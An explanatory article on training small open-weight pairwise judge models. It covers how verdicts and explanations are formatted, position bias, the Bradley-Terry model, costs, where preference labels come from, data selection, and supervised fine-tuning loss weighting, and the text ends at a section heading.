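# Small open judge models trained on pairwise comparisons with explanations

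## What a pairwise judge model does and why people train small ones

A judge model is a language model that people use to evaluate the output of other language models. In pairwise judging, the usual method, the judge reads a question and two responses, picks the better one, and often explains its choice in a few sentences. Developers use judge models because paying people to compare thousands of responses is slow and expensive, and because most open-ended questions have no answer key that a simple program could check responses against. Some judges are large general-purpose models with a suitable prompt. Others are small open-weight models, which have roughly 0.6 to 30 billion parameters that anyone can download. Researchers train these small judges on a curated set of comparisons. Each comparison has a preference label, which records which response is better, and in many datasets it also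 has a written explanation.

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives a typical example. The question mentions that a band, the Rosslyn Mountain Boys, released two albums of its own, and asks how many it would have produced with two more. Response 1 is "4". Response 2 is the unfinished sentence "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The judgment gives response 1 a score of 10 and response 2 a score of 1, so response 1 wins. The explanation is that response 2 is incomplete and doesn't answer the question, while response 1 is correct because two albums and two more make four. This is an easy case for a human reader, but all seven older automatic metrics the paper lists gave the unfinished response the higher score. These metrics measure how closely a response resembles a reference answer, and the reference answer here begins with the same four words as the unfinished response.

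### The task

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the task as a mapping:

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the two responses, V is the judge's verdict, and C is its optional explanation. The models that wrote the responses are the generators. A judge can be designed to give either C or V first. JudgeLM puts its scores first, so a user who needs only the verdict can stop the output there. Language models often do better on a problem when they write out their reasoning before the answer, and *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) trains its judge to use a similar order, with feedback first and the score last.

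The mapping doesn't specify what to do when the two responses are equally good. JudgeLM counts equal scores as a tie. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives its judge three possible verdicts, "1", "2" and "Tie". Ties also arise from a safeguard against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the response shown first or the one shown second. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses, and declared a winner only if the same response won both times. They counted any other result as a tie, and Wang and colleagues adopted the same rule. This rule gives the same label to pairs of equal quality and pairs on which the judge was inconsistent. Inconsistency can be common. When Zheng and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, its verdicts were consistent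 after the swap only 65% of the time.

Other researchers keep ties out of the data. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) excludes them from its dataset of 6,858 votes on pairs of websites, and Singh and colleagues always pair a correct response with an incorrect one, so ties cannot arise. Accuracy figures with and without ties are not directly comparable, because random guessing scores about 33% with three possible verdicts and 50% with two.

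### Pairwise, pointwise and scalar judging

Pointwise judging means scoring or classifying one response on its own. Zheng and colleagues compare it with pairwise judging. Comparing n models in all possible pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments per question, which is 45 for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred, while pointwise scoring takes one per model. Many benchmarks avoid this problem by comparing every model with one fixed baseline. But a pointwise judge may miss small differences between responses, and its absolute scores are likely to change more than relative verdicts do when someone replaces the judge model. Sometimes there is only one response to judge. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) is meant for systems that carry out a task in steps, with a judge that passes or rejects each step.

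Training a judge in one format, pairwise or pointwise, does little by itself to improve it in the other. Zangooei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer contains a hallucination, and tested it pointwise. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Training on pairwise examples alone raised the average from 74.5 to 75.9. Training on pointwise examples alone raised it to 87.9, and adding pairwise examples to those raised it to 90.4.

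A scalar reward model is a different kind of evaluator. It outputs one number per response and no text. Its developers nevertheless train it on pairwise labels, and the usual bridge from pairs to single numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

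Suppose responses A and B have scores r_A = 1.5 and r_B = 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the response that the label favours. In the example, this penalty is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B, about four times as large.

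A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so the order of presentation cannot affect the result. If it scores A above B and B above C, it must also score A above C. A judge that reads both responses together and writes a verdict has neither guarantee, but it compares the responses directly and gives reasons that a person can read and dispute. It also needs no special output layer. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024), for instance, treats judging as an instruction-following task in which the prompt contains the question and both responses, and the model generates the verdict as text.

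The two kinds of evaluator overlap, since a judge that writes text can also write numbers. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi et al., 2026), an open-source tool for running judges, prompts the judge for two scores from 0 to 10, multiplies their difference by 0.3, and converts the result into a probability with the same sigmoid. The scores of 10 and 1 in the album example would give response 1 a 94% chance of being better. Without the factor of 0.3, the figure would be 99.99%, which is too confident for most judges.

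### What people use the verdicts for

The first use is comparing models. A developer runs two models on the same questions, collects verdicts and counts wins. Wang and colleagues built PandaLM to choose training settings this way. They tuned five open models, considered 80 combinations of settings for each, and used the 7-billion-parameter PandaLM's verdicts to choose among them block by block. They then compared the results with models trained on the same data under default settings that many researchers had copied. Over 170 test instructions, human evaluators preferred the response from the PandaLM-selected version 79.8 times on average and the default version 25.2 times, and the rest were ties. This is fairly good evidence that an imperfect judge can be useful. PandaLM-7B matched human labels on only 59% of individual pairs, but many of its errors presumably cancel out over a large number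 of comparisons.

The other use is supplying a training reward. The generator produces several responses, the judge decides which is better, and training makes the favoured kind of response more likely. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* uses a single model to write two responses and then judge between them. Errors are more dangerous in this setting because training will push the generator towards any consistent bias in the judge, such as a bias towards long answers, and averaging over more judgments won't remove it. The number of judgments also grows quickly, because training needs new judgments of new responses throughout.

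### Reasons for a small open judge

The most obvious reason to train a small judge is cost. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, express the price of judging as N(αB_in + βB), where N is the number of judgments, B_in and B are the tokens (word fragments) read and written per judgment, and α and β are the prices per token. At the prices in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 100,000 judgments with 1,500 tokens in and 300 out would cost $540 with GPT-4.1 and $36 with Qwen3 8B. Judging every pair in both orders doubles these costs. Judging can also be a large part of an evaluation budget. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the file conversions they were judging.

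The cost argument has weakened since 2023, though. That year, Kim and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4 to evaluate four model variants at four sizes on 1,000 items could cost over $2,000. Companies that sell closed models now offer small ones too, and GPT-4o-mini would do the 100,000 judgments above for about $40. Lushtaku and colleagues measured prices per 1,000 judgments of $0.25 for the open Gemma 4 31B, $0.36 for the closed GPT-5.4 nano and $4.07 for the open Qwen3.5 27B. Small open judges are much cheaper than large closed ones, but not reliably cheaper than small closed ones. The comparison may be different for people who own their hardware. Zhu and colleagues reported that the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM judged 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors, or in 50 minutes if it also wrote its reasons.

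A judge that runs on an organisation's own machines doesn't send the text elsewhere, so it protects privacy regardless of price. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tests open Qwen3 judges specifically for organisations that cannot pass customer data to an outside company.

A company can also update or withdraw a closed model whenever it likes, and results from before and after the change are no longer comparable. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which several widely used benchmarks had as their judge. A downloaded model's parameters don't change. Partly for this reason, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used a local Qwen3-32B as its main judge, after checking that its rankings correlated closely with those of a closed model and a larger open one. A fixed version does not guarantee repeatable verdicts, though. *Beyond Leaderboards* records a judge that changed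 its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

These are all reasons to run a small open model, but not necessarily to train one as a judge. The case for training rests on specialisation. In 2023, untrained open models often could not do the task at all. Zhu and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B, the chat model on which they built one version of JudgeLM, failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of their test items. That problem has largely gone. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 untrained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more always returned a readable verdict. The best of the 16, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right about 90% of the time when judging whether a solution was correct, but it was given the reference answer, which makes the task much easier than comparing two open-ended responses.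 Small chat models can still fail badly on matters of taste. When asked whether an intact story or a scrambled one was more creative, several of those tested in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) mostly answered "A" regardless of which story came first.

The strongest recent result for specialisation comes from Zangooei and colleagues, whose trained Qwen3-8B averaged 90.4 on the six criteria, against 78.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 76.1 for GPT 5.6. The comparison favours the small model in one respect, because it had trained on examples from the same datasets as the test items while the large models had only a prompt. But this is also how specialisation works in practice, since someone with a narrow criterion and labelled examples of it can train a small model to apply it. *OSReward* (2026) also supports specialisation. On judging whether a computer-use task succeeded, a trained 9-billion-parameter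 judge matched the average of the closed models.

Trained judges do less well on general preferences. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges with human votes using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Skywork-Critic-70B, a trained judge, reached 0.08, while Gemma 4 31B with only a good prompt reached 0.17. Both numbers are low, partly because people disagree a lot about such pairs. The trained judge did worse despite being more than twice the size, so it seems a newer base model can help more than judge training on an older one.

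### A short history

Researchers first used prompted models as judges. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues showed that GPT-4, prompted to compare two chatbot answers, agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on their MT-Bench questions and on crowdsourced votes, about as often as people agreed with each other. Within months several groups had trained open models to do the same. PandaLM and JudgeLM learned pairwise judging from the verdicts of OpenAI's models. Auto-J, which *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) describes as covering 58 scenarios, judged both pairs and single responses and wrote critiques. Prometheus graded single responses against a user-supplied scoring guide, and *Prometheus 2* (2024) added pairwise ranking. All of these relied on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given judgments token by token. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*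 (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) found that the four judges from 2023 did well on test sets resembling their training data but fell behind GPT-4 elsewhere. From 2024 researchers also used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train judges, such as SFR-Judge, on contrasts between good and bad judgments. Reinforcement learning followed in 2025 with J1, which writes its own judgments and is rewarded when the verdict matches the label. In 2026 FairJudge and PaTaRM continued to combine pairwise and pointwise judging.

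Anyone who wants to use or build such a judge still needs to know how to train it, how well its verdicts agree with those of people and stronger models, and when to trust that measured agreement.

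## Where the comparisons, labels and explanations come from

Some training records include a reference answer as well as the question, the two responses, the preference label and the usual explanation. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) print several example records that they showed to human annotators. In one, the task is to list four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, marked with lower-case letters starting from D. Response 1 lists planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants, marked d to g. Response 2 uses capital letters and includes respiration and exercise, which both consume oxygen. Response 1 is labelled much better, and the explanation cites response 2's capital letters and false statements about respiration.

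The form of the label varies by collection. PandaLM's labels name a winner or a tie, JudgeLM's give each response a score, and HelpSteer2-Preference's labels also show how much better the winner is. A developer can convert scores or strengths into a plain verdict, but can't recover them from a verdict alone. JudgeLM puts the reference answer in the prompt, so the judge reads it before deciding, while PandaLM puts it in the output, so the judge learns to write its own response after giving its verdict and reason.

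Language models write nearly all the responses in these collections. The collections differ mainly in who supplies the labels and explanations, and in which records their makers discard.

### Labels from a teacher model

PandaLM's questions come from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions for training chat models. Five open models of about 7 billion parameters (LLaMA, Bloom, Cerebras-GPT, OPT and Pythia), each tuned on the same data with the same settings, wrote the responses. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then gave a verdict, a brief reason and a reference response for each pair, because human annotation on that scale was impractical. Wang and colleagues removed invalid outputs with hand-written rules. They also showed GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and dropped pairs with conflicting verdicts, which left 300,000 records.

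The swap filter is inexpensive and catches many bad labels. However, a verdict is most likely to flip when the two responses are close in quality, so the filtered data PandaLM trained on probably had clearer contrasts than the pairs it would judge in use. The filter also cannot catch a mistake that GPT-3.5 makes in both orders, such as preferring a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

For JudgeLM, Zhu and colleagues collected 105,000 questions from four sources, including Alpaca and ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Eleven open models answered the questions. Zhu and colleagues drew random pairs from the models' answers and the reference answer, so some pairs compared a model's answer with the reference. GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair and wrote detailed reasons. It did this twice for each question, with and without the reference in its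 prompt, and its scores and judgments changed for most pairs. Teacher labels in general depend on what the teacher knew or could see, and a judge trained on them cannot tell an informed label from a guess.

Zhu and colleagues added copies of training records with the responses and scores swapped, which encourages the judge to ignore presentation order. But each response keeps its original score in the copy, so if GPT-4 favoured a response because it came first, both records contain the error.

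Later dataset builders had further reasons to avoid teacher labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 can't easily be better than GPT-4, which scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with known labels in the categories Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4.

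### Labels from people

HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference come from the chip company Nvidia, which releases both under a licence that allows commercial use. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had the data-labelling company Scale AI assign each pair to three to five people. The annotators rated each response separately on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose a preference from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better) and wrote a justification. The scale has no zero because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage neutral answers, but annotators could declare both responses invalid. The guidelines told them to prioritise instruction following, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if two seemed otherwise equal.

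Asking for a comparison added information beyond the helpfulness scores. Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose responses had the same score.

Wang and colleagues filtered the pairs using the three annotations closest to each other. They dropped any pair where these three spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the pairs. For example, if four people gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped. They then averaged the three annotations, rounded the result, and dropped the pairs that rounded to zero, which removed another 22%. Annotations of −1, −1 and 1 average to −⅓ and round to zero, so that pair would be dropped even though two of the three people preferred response 1. About 70% of the pairs, 7,118 in all, remained after both steps.

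Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It rose from 0.489 for the raw annotations to 0.843 after the first step and 0.878 after the second. The final figure shows that the surviving labels are fairly reliable. But because the filters selected for agreement, it is a poor guide to how often trained people agree on such comparisons, and the raw figure is a better one.

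The justifications average four sentences, or roughly 100 words. Annotators had little guidance on how to write them, so the format varied. In 7.6% of the justifications, the annotator never clearly stated which response was better. Some of these annotators called the responses equal, which the scale did not allow. Wang and colleagues considered having a language model rewrite these justifications but excluded them instead, because they feared the model would invent things. They split each remaining justification into a statement of the preference and the reasons for it, so a developer can put either part first. One version of the dataset has 24,698 justifications. Another has 6,618, one per pair, each from an annotator whose own choice matched the overall label.

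When a language model classified the annotators' written justifications, 77.5% mentioned helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence and 23.6% length. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. They may be right, but this is weak evidence, because a person can prefer a response for its charm and then give its accuracy as the reason, particularly after reading guidelines that rank accuracy near the top.

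HelpSteer3-Preference is over four times as large, with 40,476 pairs from 17 generators. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree for the science and mathematics questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the multilingual questions, which cover 13 languages. They could search the internet but not use language models. Their justifications are shorter, at one or two sentences. Wang and colleagues kept the earlier filters, except that they dropped the whole pair if any annotator called both responses invalid. Kappa after filtering is 0.857 for the multilingual pairs and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the others.

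A label of 2 may not mean the same thing throughout the dataset. Scale AI's labels for the general, science and code questions cluster around −2 and 2, while the labels from another company, Translated, for the multilingual questions cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. The multilingual questions may also be easier, so that the responses differ less. The discrepancy matters mainly to developers who weight pairs by strength of preference instead of using only its direction.

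### Pairs with a label known in advance

Another approach is to construct a worse response deliberately, so that nobody needs to compare the two. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, do this in three steps:

1. A language model answers the original question x. This is the better response.
2. The model writes a new question x′ that is closely related to x but does not mean the same thing.
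3. The model writes a good answer to x′. This becomes the worse response to x.

If x asks for the cheapest way to travel from Paris to Rome, for example, x′ might ask for the fastest. A good answer to x′ can be fluent and accurate but still fail to answer x. A simpler method is to ask the model directly for a bad answer to x. A judge trained this way scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for the three-step method, presumably because deliberately bad answers are too easy to spot.

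The judge being trained writes the explanations. For each pair, it writes up to 15 judgments, and Wang and colleagues randomly keep one whose verdict matches the known label. If none matches, they discard the pair. They fine-tune the original model on the judgments they kept, use the improved judge to write new ones, and repeat.

This filter mainly removes pairs on which the judge confidently disagrees with the label. If each judgment independently has probability p of matching the label, the chance that all 15 fail is (1 − p)^15. For a judge that is guessing, p = 0.5 and the chance is about 1 in 33,000, so nearly every pair is kept, along with an explanation that may have reached the right verdict by luck. At p = 0.1 the filter discards about 21% of pairs, and at p = 0.01 about 86%. Some of the discarded pairs will have wrong labels, since nobody checked that the "worse" response really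 was worse. The others are the judge's most persistent mistakes, which are arguably what it most needs to learn from.

For some questions, a program can check the label. Wang and colleagues also built pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by sampling answers until they had one with the correct final number and one without. This guarantees that one final answer is right and the other wrong, though not that the working is sound, and it covers only a narrow kind of question. Training on these pairs gave the best Reasoning score of the sources they compared, 83.0 against 78.5 for the untrained model, but left the Chat-Hard score at about 59. Training instead on ordinary user questions that called for reasoning, with responses from the three-step method, raised Chat-Hard to 70.6.

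A judge trained on synthetic labels scored about as well on RewardBench as one trained on human ratings from HelpSteer2. Before training, the model scored 75.4. After one round, the judge trained on synthetic labels scored 83.9 and the one trained on human ratings scored 85.6. By the fourth round the synthetic version was slightly ahead, 87.7 to 87.0, and a fifth round raised its score to 88.3. However, its agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9% over the same five rounds, so most of the gain on RewardBench did not carry over to that test. These results are for a 70-billion-parameter model. A small judge can train on the same pairs, but it may not be good enough at the start to write its own explanations.

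### Explanations written to fit a label

Most public preference datasets have labels but no useful explanations. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes how the company Atla added them to train an 8-billion-parameter judge. The training mix has 577,000 records from 16 public datasets, some pairwise and some with a score or class for a single response. For each record, Atla prompted a model to argue for the correct verdict and then for an incorrect one. In a pairwise record, the incorrect verdict is that the other response is better. This produces a good and a bad judgment of the same material, which is the format DPO needs.

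The model was given each verdict before it wrote the explanation, so the explanation argues for the verdict and doesn't show how anyone could have reached it. The explanation didn't match the verdict in 23.7% of the judgments with an incorrect verdict, compared with 0.8% of those with a correct one, plausibly because a false verdict is harder to defend. Atla used a prompted checker to remove the mismatches from the judgments with correct verdicts.

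Atla also used only datasets published after 2023, reasoning that older synthetic data tends to come from weaker models. It trained on each dataset separately to decide which ones to include. For four of the largest, it scored the records with ArmoRM, an existing scalar reward model, and dropped those below a threshold that it chose by experiment. To test this filter, Atla compared records that ArmoRM had selected with a random sample of the same size, for instance 20,000 of each. Using equal sizes is the right way to separate the effect of quality from that of quantity, and few other studies do it. Selection helped a lot on some datasets and made little difference on others.

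### Quality against quantity

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for small, selected datasets. Its models are scalar reward models rather than judges that write text, so its data has labels without explanations, but the same pairs could train either kind of model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues selected about 80,000 pairs from 378,000 public ones. Of the original pairs, 93% came from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets in which a model writes both the questions and the responses. Magpie has five responses per question, and each pair consists of the responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest.

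Liu and colleagues ranked the Magpie pairs by the average ArmoRM score of the two responses. They kept the top 30% for mathematics and for code, and the top 10% of everything else. ArmoRM often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from two 70-billion-parameter models. Liu and colleagues considered this a bias and subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from the older large model's. After these small adjustments, only 42 of the small model's 98,000 pairs made it into the final set.

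They also used safety data in which the correct response is to refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones. An early version of their reward model did well on the ordinary pairs, so they dropped those and kept the adversarial ones, which disguise the nature of the request. Adding all the adversarial pairs hurt the model's general judgment more than it helped with safety. They therefore kept only those the early model had classified correctly, which left pairs of medium difficulty.

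They compared the results on RewardBench with those from another group's mixture of 700,000 pairs:

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000, other group's mixture | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| 378,000, before selection | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| 80,000, after selection | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement that Liu and colleagues summarise as quality over quantity comes from replacing the 700,000 pairs with a different collection, which raises the scores by 4.9 and 4.5 points. Selecting pairs from that collection adds only 0.7 and 1.2 points. This smaller gain could come from the choice of pairs or from the new balance of sources, because selection also cut Magpie's share from 93% to about 73%. A comparison with 80,000 random pairs in the same balance would have separated the two causes. The table does show that nearly four-fifths of the pool was unnecessary for this benchmark,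 which is useful to anyone paying for the training.

The phrase "for this benchmark" matters. RewardBench was the only test in the comparison, and the selection favoured mathematics, code and safety, which are large parts of it. Liu and colleagues later refined the set further and reached 96.8 with the larger model, but kept that version back, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected a better reward signal or overfitting. (The RewardBench team had also told them of overlap between some of their prompts and the benchmark.)

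Outside tests suggest that the doubt was justified. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on several datasets and tested it on two newer benchmarks. RM-Bench includes wrong responses that may differ from the right ones by a single word, and it varies the responses' length and formatting. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions. The model scored 73.6 on RM-Bench and 64.9 on JudgeBench when trained on the Skywork pairs, and 77.3 and 68.6 when trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, which has less than a tenth as many pairs. The comparison isn't neutral, because Nvidia built HelpSteer2-Preference, but the choice of benchmarks alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

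In the same experiments, how good the data looked depended on the test. A model trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference scored 78.5 on RM-Bench, while one trained on only the multilingual fifth scored 82.4, apparently because it was less affected by length. On JudgeBench's coding questions, training on the code pairs alone gave 54.8, compared with 66.7 for the science pairs. JudgeBench counts only whether the code works. Wang and colleagues had asked the expert programmers who labelled the code pairs to consider comments and coding style too, so their labels may still be very good for someone who wants readable code.

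In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that quantity still matters. They gathered 40 million public pairs, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In their first stage, people label a "gold" set, and language models label a larger "silver" set with similar gold examples in the prompt. They train a reward model on the silver labels, test it on the gold ones, and use the results to decide how many similar new pairs to retrieve. They retrieve eight if the probability p that the model gives to the correct response is 0.5 or less, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, otherwise. For example, they retrieve four pairs when p = 0.6 and one when p = 0.9. This is nearly the reverse of the 2024 safety filter, since it concentrates labelling where the model does badly.

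The second stage uses no human labelling. It keeps pairs whose existing label agrees with the reward model and sends the rest to language models. A second reward model, trained only on the human-verified pairs, provides a further check.

In an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding more curated pairs kept helping. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The final models also did well across seven benchmarks, where the 1.7-billion-parameter version averaged 75.2 and the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model averaged 73.8.

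Liu and colleagues also tested where the improvement comes from, within a single round of the first stage. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, the gain from human labels depended heavily on what the labelers had to work with. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when labelers also had notes on what a good response to that question would need, and 3.2 when they also had search engines, language models and a strict procedure. Labels from people who could not check the facts may improve a model little more than labels from another model.

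All of these filters remove contested cases along with bad labels, usually in unknown proportions. For Skywork-Reward-V2, however, Liu and colleagues took pairs from the 14 million they had rejected, reversed their labels and added them to the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the rejected pairs must have been mislabelled, not just difficult. Reversing the label doesn't help when the two responses are about equal, and the HelpSteer filters remove such pairs from training. The public release of HelpSteer3-Preference still includes the pairs whose preference scores average to zero, so a developer who wants a judge to recognise close calls could train on them as ties.

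## Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts and explanations

Supervised fine-tuning turns each record into a prompt and a target. The prompt is made from a template, which is fixed wording with empty slots, and contains the question, the two responses and an instruction to compare them. The target is what a good judge would write next, usually a verdict and an explanation. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the target given the prompt. The model can keep its ordinary output layer. PandaLM, for example, writes its verdict as text and has no separate classification head.

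### The loss and the usual settings

Let x be the prompt and y₁, …, y_T the tokens of the target. The loss for one record is the average cross-entropy:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token that the model predicts with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. The sum includes only the target tokens, so training doesn't push the model to reproduce the questions and responses in the prompt. Zangooei and colleagues mask the prompt in this way. At each position, the model receives the target's earlier tokens, even where it would have generated different ones.

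The training settings are mostly conventional. For PandaLM, Wang and colleagues trained a LLaMA model for two epochs (passes through the data) on eight A100 graphics processors, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With 300,000 records and 128 records per update, the two epochs took roughly 4,700 updates. Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for JudgeLM, but trained for three epochs. The maximum length deserves more attention than it usually gets. PandaLM's inputs were cut off at 1,024 tokens and JudgeLM's limit was 2,048, which leaves little room for a question, two long responses and a judgment.

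PandaLM and JudgeLM used full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter. The cheaper alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is a small number called the rank, and α sets the scale of the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 32 adjusts about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Zangooei and colleagues used rank 32 to train Qwen3-8B, with a separate adapter for each of their six criteria. They trained for four epochs on small sets of 1,538 to 2,684 examples per criterion, with higher learning rates, between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. An organisation with several narrow criteria can keep one copy of the base model and swap the adapters.

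### How little the verdict weighs

Suppose a target has 120 explanation tokens and one verdict token. The verdict then has 1/121 of the weight in the average, or 0.8%. Suppose also that the explanation tokens cost 1.0 each on average and that the model is guessing, so the correct verdict has probability 0.5 and costs 0.69. The loss is

(120 × 1.0 + 0.69) / 121 = 0.997.

If the model learns to give the correct verdict a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token falls to 0.11 and the average loss over all tokens falls to 0.993. This is a large improvement in judging, but the model could achieve the same reduction by raising the typical probability of each explanation token from 36.8% to 37.0%, which might only require imitating the teacher's phrasing slightly more closely. PandaLM's training targets also contain a reference response, so the verdict accounts for an even smaller share of its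 loss.

The model still learns the verdict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the gradient of a single token's loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token as p − 1, where p is that token's current probability. A verdict at p = 0.5 therefore produces a gradient of magnitude 0.5, while a predictable word at p = 0.98 produces one of 0.02. Many words in an explanation are predictable, so the verdict's share of the useful signal is probably larger than 0.8%. But a falling training loss is poor evidence that the verdicts are improving, so a developer needs to track verdict accuracy separately.

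Several recipes change how much each part of the output counts in the loss. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to classify user requests as safe or unsafe. It averages the loss separately within the reasoning, the label, the explanation and the formatting, then takes a weighted sum of the averages. With equal weights, the single verdict token in the example above would count as much as all 120 explanation tokens together. Islam and colleagues chose their weights by intuition and found that the exact values mattered little. They attribute most of the benefit to the separate averaging.

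*Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) also averages the loss on the reasoning and the answer separately, and halves the weight on the reasoning over the course of training. It tests three models that answer questions about images, on two benchmarks each. In all six comparisons, accuracy was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Where the gain was largest, the share of outputs that never reached an answer also fell from 4.8% to 2.8%, so much of that gain may come from finishing more outputs rather than from better reasoning.

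A more extreme option is to keep the reasoning in the target but compute the loss only on the final decision, as *Why2Speak* (2026) does for a model that decides whether to intervene.

None of these models is a pairwise judge, and reweighting may help less when the explanation comes before the verdict. A typical explanation already makes clear which response is better, so the verdict token is easy to predict and adds almost nothing to the loss, whatever its weight. The decision happens earlier, at the first words that favor one response, such as "Response 2 fails to". Putting extra weight on the last token would miss these words. The work on critical tokens searches for such points directly by replacing one token at a time and checking whether the final answer becomes wrong.

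### Verdict first or explanation first

A language model writes from left to right, so the judge's verdict can draw on its written explanation only if the explanation comes first in the training target. An explanation written after the verdict can only justify it, although training on explanations may still improve verdicts indirectly, because the same parameters produce both. Writing the explanation first lets the judge work through a calculation or notice an error before it decides, but a mistake in the explanation can also lead it to the wrong verdict. Training doesn't prepare the judge well for this, because the verdict in the training text always follows a finished explanation from the dataset, while in use it follows whatever the judge has just written.

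JudgeLM gives its scores before its explanations, mainly for speed. Writing the explanations as well takes about 17 times as long, and a judge that explains first has to spend that time on every verdict.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two orders using the 7-billion-parameter model and 3,500 training records:

| Target order | Agreement with GPT-4 | Changed towards the first position | Changed towards the second position |
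|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | 75.9% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| Explanation first | 75.5% | 15.1% | 10.6% |

The last two columns give the share of pairs whose result changed when the responses swapped places, split by which position benefited. Writing the explanation first balanced these changes more evenly between the two positions, so the errors cancelled out better over many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this order reduces position bias, but the total share of changed results barely moved, from 26.6% to 25.6%.

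This was also a weak test of reasoning before judging. It placed GPT-4's explanations before the scores, but GPT-4 had apparently written them to justify scores it had already given, since the explanations in the JudgeLM data contain phrases such as "hence the low score".

### Reading a probability from the verdict

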